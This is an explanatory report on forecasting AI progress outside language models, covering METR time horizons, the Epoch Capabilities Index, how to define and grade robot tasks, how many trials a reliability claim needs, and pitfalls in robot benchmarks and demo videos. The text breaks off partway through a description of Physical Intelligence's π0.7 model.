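# Forecasting AI progress in robotics, scientific design and autonomous systems

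## AI outside language models and how its progress differs

A language model is an AI system that learns mainly from human text, often with images, and that writes text, code and instructions to tools. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose language models at a given date. Most published forecasts of AI progress are about these systems. But robots, self-driving cars, drones and the models that predict protein shapes or next week's weather are AI too. They learn from different data, make different kinds of mistakes and improve at different rates, so a forecaster cannot use chatbot progress to predict when a useful household robot will arrive.

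### Three families of systems

One family consists of robots that handle objects. In 2024, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence presented π0, a model that lets a robot take laundry out of a dryer and fold it. π0 is a robot policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Specifically, it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its training data come largely from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, either to record data or to get a job done. Researchers score a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts at a defined task that succeed under stated conditions. They call it transfer when a policy succeeds with objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were not in the training data.

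Autonomous vehicles and drones have a different task, which is mostly to reach a destination without hitting anything. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. A common measure for cars that still have a safety driver is miles between interventions, the average distance a car drives before a person has to take over.

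The remaining family has no physical body and consists of models that design or predict molecules, materials and weather. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. AlphaFold is a biological design model in the broad sense, meaning a model that learns from biological data and predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other molecules. When such a model proposes something new, the relevant figure is the hit rate, the share of laboratory-tested designs that work as intended. Some of that testing now happens in automated laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out.

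### Where the boundary runs

The data that success at a task depends on is a better test than architecture for separating language models from other AI. ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, uses the transformer, the same type of neural network that underlies ChatGPT, and it learns in a similar way, by guessing missing items in a sequence. But its sequences are proteins, so more English text would not improve it.

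By that test, ESM-2 falls entirely outside language models. π0 is a mixed case because it contains a small language model already trained on text and images, and Physical Intelligence then trained π0 on recordings of robots. A better language model might help π0 interpret the instruction "put the mug behind the kettle", but would less obviously help it grip the mug.

Frontier models have also begun to steer robots directly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built robot systems on RoboDojo, a public test with a simulated two-arm robot. Anthropic also says the model's skill with physical robots has improved, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the comparison with purpose-built systems took place in simulation. Still, the report is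 a reason not to treat robotics as fully separate from language models. The following sections use "carry-over" to mean the effect of language-model progress on progress in another field, the size of which is an empirical question.

### What planners usually extrapolate

Two measures dominate forecasts of language models. The better known is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Thomas Kwa and Ben West led the work.

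As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then lets the AI system try each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, and a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for 12 hours. In an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein gives a feel for the scale. Picking out the file most likely to hold a password takes seconds, a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal word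 codes someone has scrambled takes about eight hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizon estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's interval for the last estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

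METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

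The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single score that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Epoch fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By late 2026, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score at the current pace of Epoch's trend line gives a frontier score of about 168 in November 2026.

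The table gives the rates of progress. A doubling time is how long a measure, such as the time horizon, takes to double. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. METR's figures date from January 2026, before the November update added the longer tasks. The last row is based on METR's investigation inside Anthropic, as reported in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

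| Measure | Period | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | doubles every 196 days | METR |
| 50% time horizon | since 2023 | doubles every 131 days (interval 107–161) | METR |
| 50% time horizon | since 2024 | doubles every 89 days | METR |
| ECI, best score | since September 2024 | 14 points a year | Epoch AI |
| ECI, models without reasoning | since September 2024 | 6 points a year | Epoch AI |
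| Anthropic's internal version of the ECI | since October 2025 | 1.9 times its earlier rate (interval 1.5–2.8) | The Indian Express |

The choice of row matters because, over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 13, while one of 89 days multiplies it by nearly 300. The index and the horizon show roughly the same recent speed. The writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at a similar pace, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

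Anthropic's acceleration is harder to use in forecasts. METR attributes most of it to AI helping with the research, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to the whole period includes the progress made over that easier range.

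The main limitation for forecasting robots or proteins is that METR's tasks are, by its own account, primarily software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, though it has also studied other domains and found similar exponential trends at different levels. Rein gives three reasons for the focus on software: METR's main worries about catastrophic risk lie there, developers concentrate on it, and a computer can check the answers. He calls it "basically a legitimate concern" that this focus overstates what the systems can do elsewhere.

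### Why other fields may move at another speed

Training data are the most obvious difference. Language models started with a large share of everything people had written. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that computing power limits general-purpose language models more than data do, and that public text and other media can support several more years of growth. It acknowledges that particular applications can run short of data. Robotics looks like one of them, because there is no collection of recorded hand movements comparable in size to the internet, and teleoperation yields an hour of recording per hour of work. Some other fields have more data. Weather models can learn from decades of measurements, and a fleet of cars collects data as it drives.

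Feedback is also slower and more expensive. Developers have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where software can check success immediately. METR says about 1,000 runs of its tasks should in theory take around a day. A single robot that takes five minutes per attempt, including resetting the scene, would need about 83 hours for 1,000 attempts. Laboratory tests of a designed protein can take weeks, and clinical trials take years. Simulation speeds up feedback where the simulator is accurate enough. Weather is again the exception, since anyone can check a one-day forecast the next day.

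Mistakes are also harder to undo in the physical world. A programmer can delete bad code and ask again, but a car that misjudges a cyclist gets no second attempt. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* highlights differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. Software scores every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require the system to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few heavily penalise mistakes. City driving is the opposite in nearly every respect. METR also does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks. Yet a taxi service with 10,000 trips a day and a 99% success rate would have 100 failed trips a day. The trend in 50% horizons is a poor guide to when a system will exceed 99% reliability.

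Hardware also affects the pace of progress. A company can copy a new language model to thousands of servers as soon as it is ready, but each additional robot needs motors, joints, sensors and someone to repair it. A drone has to carry its battery and computer, which limits how large a model it can run. A control policy that works on one robot arm may fail on another with a different gripper. Most of these limits don't apply to biological design models until someone has to make the molecules they design.

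These are reasons to expect progress at a different speed, usually a slower one, but they apply more to some fields than to others. Epoch AI judges that AI tools already give the best available predictions of protein structure and weather, but it expects the physical parts of scientific research to have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. Progress can be very fast on a narrow problem with a good archive of past answers, so it seems wrong to assume the same slowdown for everything outside language models.

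### Capability, reliability and deployment

Forecasts often mix up three claims. Capability in a test means a system can do a task under stated conditions, at least some of the time. Reliability in use means it keeps succeeding on the cases that come up in ordinary work, including the awkward ones. Wide deployment means many people or firms use it for that work.

Even for language models, the gaps between benchmark results and real work are large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, at 80% success, systems manage real tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as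 long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's times come from people new to a project, who are slower than insiders. Naam notes that observers had put this effect at up to a factor of ten, which would still leave a gap.

AI systems are sometimes deployed before they are reliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. The success rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of the agents a day, even though they still failed about half the time on those tasks. Using agents this unreliable makes sense where a person can inspect and discard a failed attempt, but not in a surgical robot.

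In physical fields, the stages of development usually follow a stricter order, with longer waits between them. Waymo gave a driverless ride on public roads in 2015 but didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. Epoch AI expects that any drugs approved through clinical trials by 2030 will be ones that were already in development in 2025, however much design models improve in the meantime.

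### The steps of a forecast

A forecaster first defines the task and the conditions, then measures how often current systems succeed. They project that success rate from its past trend or from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates performance to training data, model size or compute (the amount of calculation). They check the projection against rates of progress in comparable fields and adjust it for how much they estimate progress in language models will carry over. They then add the time from a working system to wide use, and compare the resulting date with the one the strategic plan assumes.

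## Defining a physical task and measuring how reliably a robot does it

The forecast "robots will fold laundry by 2028" can't be scored because it doesn't specify what kind of laundry. One could argue that it has already come true, since robots from the start-up DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months. It could also seem far off if it covers a family's laundry, which includes jeans, inside-out T-shirts and sheets. A forecaster has to settle which task the question covers before looking at any success rate.

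### Writing a task that can be judged

A usable definition specifies the objects, the setting, the speed limit, the human help allowed and the transfer required. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, defines and grades 14 robot tasks and offers good models. Its laundry task covers T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters, but excludes anything that needs unbuttoning first. The robot may take up to ten times as long as an average person, and a fold passes if an average person would find it satisfactory. In the cable insertion task, the robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer's case, and the computer must then start and work normally, which leaves little room for dispute about whether the robot succeeded.

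A task definition needs to specify what human help is allowed, since a person may prepare the scene, free a stuck robot, or take over remotely. Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan calls for a person in the rare cases where it can't handle an item. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Both systems count as autonomous under a loose definition. A strict definition sets a maximum number of interventions per hour and specifies whether an attempt that needed one is a failure.

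Transfer also comes in degrees. *OTTER* (2025) follows good practice by listing trained and unseen tasks separately in its tests of a robot policy, also called OTTER. But one trained task is to put a red cube into a black bowl, and one unseen task is to put a yellow cube into a black bowl. Success on the unseen task would show mild transfer to a new object, but it is little evidence that the robot could work in a new kitchen or make a new kind of movement. The task definition should state whether the object, the setting or the movement must be new.

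The scoring rule can also change the result. In the OTTER tests, a pick-and-place attempt earns 0.5 for picking up the right object and 1 if the robot also puts it in the right place. A robot that always picks up the right object but always drops it on the way would never complete the task, yet it would average 50%, the same as a robot that completes the task in half its attempts and scores zero in the rest.

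Here is how the laundry forecast might look with the gaps filled:

> By 31 December 2028, a robot on general sale folds a basket of 20 clean items (T-shirts, trousers, sweaters and towels) that belong to the household, in a home where its developer has never collected data. It gets one spoken instruction and two hours, with no remote control and no physical help. A run succeeds if two people with no tie to the developer accept at least 18 of the 20 items. The robot succeeds in at least 90 of 100 runs, spread over 50 homes.

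Something close to this has already happened in a commercial laundry, with towels instead of clothes. If the developer could record training data in each home first, robots would probably reach the goal years sooner. Forecasters who disagree about household robots may only be thinking of different versions of the task.

### Epoch's grades of February 2026

Rivière and Denain place each task in one of five stages based on the best available robot of any shape. They count only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots in use today because they follow scripts.

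| Stage | What it requires | Tasks at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Fragments of the task shown, core abilities unproven even in controlled settings | Furniture assembly, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills shown under severe constraints | Cables inside a PC case, precise insertion of small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
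| Validated in lab | Most abilities shown in controlled settings with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value, at the field's safety and quality thresholds | Picking items of varying fragility and weight, underwater navigation |

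Warehouse picking is the only handling task in the top stage, which requires over 99% reliability across items as different as a cardboard box and a bag of crisps. Vulcan picks and stows such items at close to human speed. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads heavy boxes from containers and appears to be faster than people. The reliability estimate, above 99% and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists, so it is weaker evidence than a published log. The setting also makes the work much easier, since Vulcan barely moves and works in an area without people, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right container.

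Robots' success rates and speed at folding laundry depend on the item. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots take about five times as long as a person on towels and at least ten times as long on jeans. An inside-out T-shirt takes about twenty times as long, which is too slow to meet the task's speed requirement. DYNA's robot folded over 850 napkins in a 24-hour run at roughly 60% of human speed, with 99.4% success and no human intervention. Skills also transfer to some extent, as a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 new items in an unfamiliar home. Rivière and Denain rate the task no higher than "validated in lab" because no company had put a robot to commercial work on the full range of basic clothing.

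Cable insertion gets a lower grade because no robot had attempted it in the cramped inside of a PC case, as the definition requires. One research robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability and human speed for humanoids that plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, which is harder because the cables twist and sag. But all these robots work on ports they can easily reach.

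Work on robotic furniture assembly had barely begun. The task requires a robot to build something comparable to an IKEA dressing table, without having trained on that model, in at most four times as long as an average person needs. The closest attempt was a robot at Berkeley that positioned planks while a person drove the screws. It handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had purpose-built handles. Nobody had shown a robot using the tools or handling the brackets, screws and differently shaped parts, and there was no meaningful success rate to report.

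Navigation is well ahead of manipulation. All three navigation tasks on the list had reached pilot or production deployment, compared with one of the other eleven. Rivière and Denain explain this mainly by tolerance for error. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces to manage, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to reality more reliably. They consider speed a smaller obstacle, since a slow robot can make up for it by working 20 hours a day. They think the main obstacle for most handling tasks is transfer, which few demonstrations test at all.

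The grades depend on how demanding each definition is, so a forecaster who uses a grade also needs to use its definition. Cooking is in the bottom stage partly because the task requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, whereas the underwater task requires no manipulation.

### Grades that later results have overtaken

Package sorting has moved up from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment", according to a company's own report. Rivière and Denain gave it the lower rating because they knew of no real-world deployment. Their main evidence was an uncut one-hour video in which a Figure humanoid sorted packages with a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than an average worker. In August, the Shenzhen company X Square Robot (2026) announced that its system was already operating on a live parcel-sorting line. In a public test in Beijing, the system sorted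 10,000 parcels in 5 hours and 14 minutes, or one every 1.9 seconds. More than one robot took part, so the speed isn't directly comparable with one worker's, and the company gave no error rate. This evidence isn't enough to rate the task "production".

The evidence that robots can insert cables is stronger than it was, but the grade should stay the same. In November, Nvidia presented GR00T 2, which it calls a world action model. It predicts the next seconds of video together with the movements that would produce them. According to a Russian news report, *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a robot running GR00T 2 plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 runs, while a second AI model planned the steps and checked progress. This is an advance on inserting rigid connectors, because network cables are flexible. However, the task requires working inside a case,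 and a switch has its ports in a row on the outside.

The same system assembled a toy plane, a tractor and a toy car from scattered parts, succeeding in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each. These results weaken one reason for furniture assembly's low grade, because the robots handled varied parts over many steps. They don't meet the definition of furniture assembly, which requires an unfamiliar furniture model and a result sturdy enough for normal use. Nvidia's researchers also acknowledge that GR00T 2 sometimes misses subtle errors such as a half-turned screw, which is a serious weakness in a robot that builds furniture.

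Bedroom tidying is the hardest to judge. X Square Robot says its robots have worked beside professional cleaners in customers' homes since March, and that it began placing robots with households for longer stays in May. This could count as a pilot, but it is unclear how much of the cleaning the robots finish and how much the cleaners do. Until someone publishes that split, the February grade seems safer.

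### What a demonstration video can hide

Much of the evidence about robots is video, and even a genuine video can mislead. The examples below come from Rivière and Denain.

| What the video can hide | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | No explicit claim of autonomy; an operator or control equipment in view | 1X's humanoid Neo watered plants, apparently under human control |
| Speeded footage | A speed label; people, liquids or falling objects that move too fast | SkildAI's clip of a robot putting earphones in their case changes speed as it runs |
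| Resets and preparation | Cuts between attempts; objects that always start in the same place; parts made ready in advance | The cooking robot Zippy used ingredients that people had already peeled and cut |
| Selected takes | Short clips with no count of attempts | Most edited clips, in contrast to Figure's uncut hour of package sorting |
| Training on the test objects | The same object throughout; movements that don't depend on looking | Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key the right way without looking at the keyhole |

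Some developers disclose these conditions. A clip in NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025), on an earlier model in the GR00T series, is labeled "2.5x speed", so a viewer can divide the robot's apparent speed by 2.5 to get its real speed. If there is no label, a viewer can judge the playback speed nearly as well from a clock or a person walking past.

The Robot Olympics is a set of challenges that includes inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, its designer recalls expecting these two tasks to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. He says that learning such a task takes hundreds of teleoperated runs. The company reports that it collected under nine hours of data for most of the tasks, and its average success rate on them was about 52%.

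The videos show that a robot with cameras and a simple gripper can learn these tasks, which surprised the person who had chosen them for their difficulty. They don't show that it can open other doors. At the robot's 52% success rate, a film crew needs about two takes on average to get a good one. Even a robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so a single successful clip proves only that the success rate isn't zero.

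### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot has never failed in testing. How many attempts must it have made before anyone can claim a success rate above 99%?

If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A robot whose true rate is exactly 99% should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. That gives

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

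and the test needs 299 attempts. For 99.9% the same calculation gives 2,995. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half. The table adds the time that one robot would need at five minutes per attempt.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Attempts with no failure | Attempts with one failure | Robot time with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 2.4 hours |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 5 hours |
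| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 250 hours |

When a robot has no failures in n trials, a quick shortcut puts the upper limit on its failure rate at roughly 3/n. Applying it shows that many announcements support weaker claims than they suggest. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that a humanoid running a smaller version of GR00T 2 served popcorn successfully in all 48 tests. By the exact formula, this supports a success rate above 94%. The 19 successes in 20 with network cables support only a rate above 78%. DYNA's napkin run is much longer, but a 99.4% success rate over 850 attempts implies about five failures, which puts the lower limit near 98.8%, so even a full day of folding didn't quite establish 99%. The laundry question above has the same weakness, because 90 successes in 100 runs would support only a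 true rate above about 84%. It is still a fair question, as long as everyone understands that it is about the observed score rather than the true success rate.

Reliability figures above 99% usually come from deployed systems. A warehouse arm makes thousands of picks in normal operation, whereas a laboratory would need someone to run trials for weeks to collect as many.

The arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but in robot trials they often aren't. If a gripper can't hold one particular mug, it will probably fail on that mug every time. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per object and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same object. With 10 objects, 30 attempts on each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 attempts give about as much information as 77 independent ones.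 With 100 objects and three attempts on each, they would give as much as 250. Spreading the same robot time over more objects and rooms is nearly always more informative than repeating attempts on the same ones.

No number of trials covers conditions outside the test, either. Three thousand perfect folds under bright laboratory lights are evidence about bright laboratories.

### Jobs with many steps

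Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job, a job of k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ. A 20-step job therefore succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. For it to succeed 90% of the time, each step must be about 99.5% reliable.

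The assumption of independence matters here too, but this time dropping it can raise the predicted success rate. Suppose that in half of all homes every step succeeds, while in the other half each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average per step is still 95%, but the 20-step job now succeeds 56% of the time because the failures cluster in the difficult homes. A forecaster who multiplies average step rates may therefore be too pessimistic about the overall success rate and too optimistic about the difficult homes, where only 12% of jobs succeed.

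Recovery from errors changes the result much more. Let r be the share of failed steps that the robot notices and can attempt once more, with the same chance of success as before. The success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p) · r · p

Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of completing each step of a 20-step job. If it can't recover from failures, it completes the whole job 36% of the time. If it catches half its failures and retries the step once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 97.4% and it completes the job 59% of the time. The job's success rate rises to 79% if the robot catches 80% of its failures, and to 95% if it catches all of them. A developer can therefore make a robot much more reliable at long jobs by improving how often it catches failures, without improving its manipulation.

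In Nvidia's toy assembly tests, GR00T 2 completed 97 or 98 of 100 assemblies when a reasoning model split the job into stages, tracked progress and decided what to do next. Without the reasoning model, GR00T 2 completed between 71 and 84, depending on the toy, and a simpler set-up that used only the fine-tuned policy completed between 23 and 69. The reasoning model planned the work as well as checking it, so recovery from errors doesn't explain all of the improvement.

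Three things limit a robot's ability to recover from errors. The robot has to notice the error, which is hard when, for example, a half-turned screw looks much like a finished one. The error also has to be reversible. Rivière and Denain rate cooking as especially hard partly because its timing makes mistakes, such as burning an onion, impossible to undo. Finally, checking takes time. When the GR00T 2 system sorted rubbish, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, according to Infobae. If the task definition sets a strict time limit, some attempts that succeed after a recovery could count as failures.

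### Comparing kinds of test

Simulation is the cheapest way to run thousands of attempts, and it starts every robot policy from identical conditions. However, simulated benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. RLBench has 100 tasks for a single robot arm, some as simple as reaching for a target. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 everyday activities, many of which require a robot to move through a house and change many objects in the right order, so a method can score high on RLBench and low on BEHAVIOR-1K.

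Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. The finding that spread most widely, reported by Ticong (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, is that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks. This doesn't contradict the 95% that Physical Intelligence reports for T-shirts and shorts, because a household average depends on which chores are included and how much of each one the robot has to finish.

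Averages can hide large differences between settings within one benchmark too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) measures robustness by running the same VLAs under many different simulated settings. OpenVLA-OFT has results for 21 of them, with an average success rate of 78%. It succeeded every time in four settings and never in two. X-VLA succeeded 98% of the time in one of the two settings where OpenVLA-OFT always failed. In another setting, X-VLA succeeded less than 2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 77%. A buyer could not tell from either model's average whether it would fail in a building that resembled one of these settings.

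Simulation can rank robot policies correctly while overstating how often they succeed. Nvidia tested two versions of GR00T 2 on tasks for a robot called Dexter, both in a video simulation and on the physical machine. The better version scored 77% in simulation and 70% in reality, and the weaker one scored 64% and 50%. The simulated score was therefore 7 points too high for the better version and 14 points too high for the weaker one. This supports using simulation to compare policies and track progress, but simulated scores should be adjusted downward before being treated as real success rates. The same caution applies to results on RoboDojo and DexBench. SBS's *엔비디아, 2세대 로봇 두뇌 공개…"시연 5번에 95% 성공* reports that DexBench is a new set of 15 tasks from retail, logistics, manufacturing and hospitality that Nvidia developed with the Korean start-up RLWRLD.

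**Independent comparison on real robots.** *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) was modelled on the public contests in which users compare two chatbots. Evaluators at seven universities all used the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and hid their identities from the evaluator. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from closely matched starting conditions. They then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why.

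To turn preferences into a ranking, such contests commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that evaluators prefer A to B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

so a difference of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. Robot comparisons break one of its assumptions, because the task changes each time. If a task is far too easy or far too hard for both policies, the result says little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for how hard each kind of task is and for how well each policy suits it, and estimated all of them from the preferences alone.

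RoboArena collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. It also ran every policy on every task as a reference. The ranking from RoboArena's comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from conventional testing on a fixed set of tasks, and it needed no more attempts. Developers also can't easily train for the test, since nobody knows the tasks in advance.

The drawback for forecasters is that a ranking doesn't show how often a policy succeeds. A policy that wins 75% of its comparisons might complete 20% of its tasks or 95%. If all policies improve together, the ranking doesn't change. The progress scores help if they are reported alongside the ranking.

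Some teams have also gamed the tournament design. Once the ranking began to matter, they volunteered as evaluators and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, according to the robotics newsletter post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. A team that could guess which policy was its own might drop the comparisons it was losing. An earlier post, *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, argues that tournaments suit robotics because they need fewer expensive trials. That still seems right, but the organisers have to check that evaluators finish their assigned comparisons.

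X Square Robot's newest model, WALL-OSS-1.0, completed 55.1% of 312 tasks on physical robots, without demonstrations or adjustments for individual tasks. Evaluators freely chose the tasks, which included handling unknown objects, using tools and coordinating two arms. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) stresses that the figure is the company's own and isn't the probability that the robot will follow any given instruction in a home or warehouse.

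If the company counted one attempt per task, 55.1% means 172 successes, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 61%. The sample is a reasonable size, but the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Evaluators who know a robot tend to ask for things it might plausibly do, and a second group with other habits could get 35% or 75% from the same machine. RoboArena addresses this by running two policies on each task, so that an easy task is easy for both. A single success rate on freely chosen tasks lacks such a comparison, but X Square could provide one by running an older model on the same 312 tasks.

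The company's previous test doesn't provide it. In May, X Square Robot (2026) tested Wall-OSS-0.5 on a fixed set of 17 tasks and scored it by progress, so a half-finished task earned partial credit. Its average on unseen tasks was 53.6. Although close, that score isn't comparable to the 55.1% success rate, because a robot that gets halfway through every task scores 50 for progress and 0% for success. The two scores therefore can't be used to measure how fast the models improved over the six months between tests.

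**Tasks that had to pass a threshold.** In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) announced GR00T 2 for Nvidia at a robotics conference in Austin. The best-known figures for GR00T 2 come from a test of 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. The average success rate was 40% with no demonstrations of the task, 71% with one and 95% with five. Five demonstrations amount to under three minutes of robot data, and the fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on a single gaming graphics card. If the result holds up, teaching a robot a new task now takes very little data and computing.

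Nvidia, however, chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, according to Infobae, which cites Nvidia's documentation via the technology site TechRepublic. This selection made an average below 80% very unlikely, whatever the model's general ability. Suppose Nvidia had tried 100 tasks and the 50 it left out averaged 40% after five demonstrations. Combined with the reported 95%, that would give an average of 67.5% over all 100. To judge the model's general ability, a reader would first need to know how many tasks Nvidia rejected.

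The selection probably also raises the 40% and 71% figures, since tasks that a model masters after five demonstrations are likely to be ones it could already partly do. The rise from 40% to 95% is better evidence than any of the three success rates alone, because it compares the same tasks throughout. It shows that a few demonstrations help a lot on tasks where they help at all. Nvidia also reports that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once with no demonstrations. That is 80% of the tasks, double the average success rate over the same attempts.

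The success rates of 55.1% for WALL-OSS-1.0 and 40% for GR00T 2 don't show which model is better, although both come from physical robots without task-specific training. The tasks differed, one company filtered them by later success, and neither result is independent. Blind, paired trials of both models on tasks that outsiders choose would give a proper comparison. For projecting progress, the most useful record would come from running the same written task a few hundred times on each new version of a model, with the same limits on time and help, but few developers publish one.

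## Projecting robot skill from training data, model size and compute

Since few developers test successive models on the same task, most projections of robot skill start from a model's hours of training data, parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and compute. A scaling law converts a forecast of these inputs into a forecast of performance. The reliability of that forecast depends on how much each hour of data improves the model.

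### How π0.7 turns an instruction into movement

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a successor to the laundry-folding π0. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of about 5 billion parameters with two main parts. Gemma3, a language model from Google that also takes in images, accounts for 4 billion. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, generates the movements. They control the robot in a loop:

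1. A separate planning model breaks the task into short steps, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator with 14 billion parameters produces subgoal images, which are pictures of what the robot's cameras should see once the step is done. It makes new ones whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.
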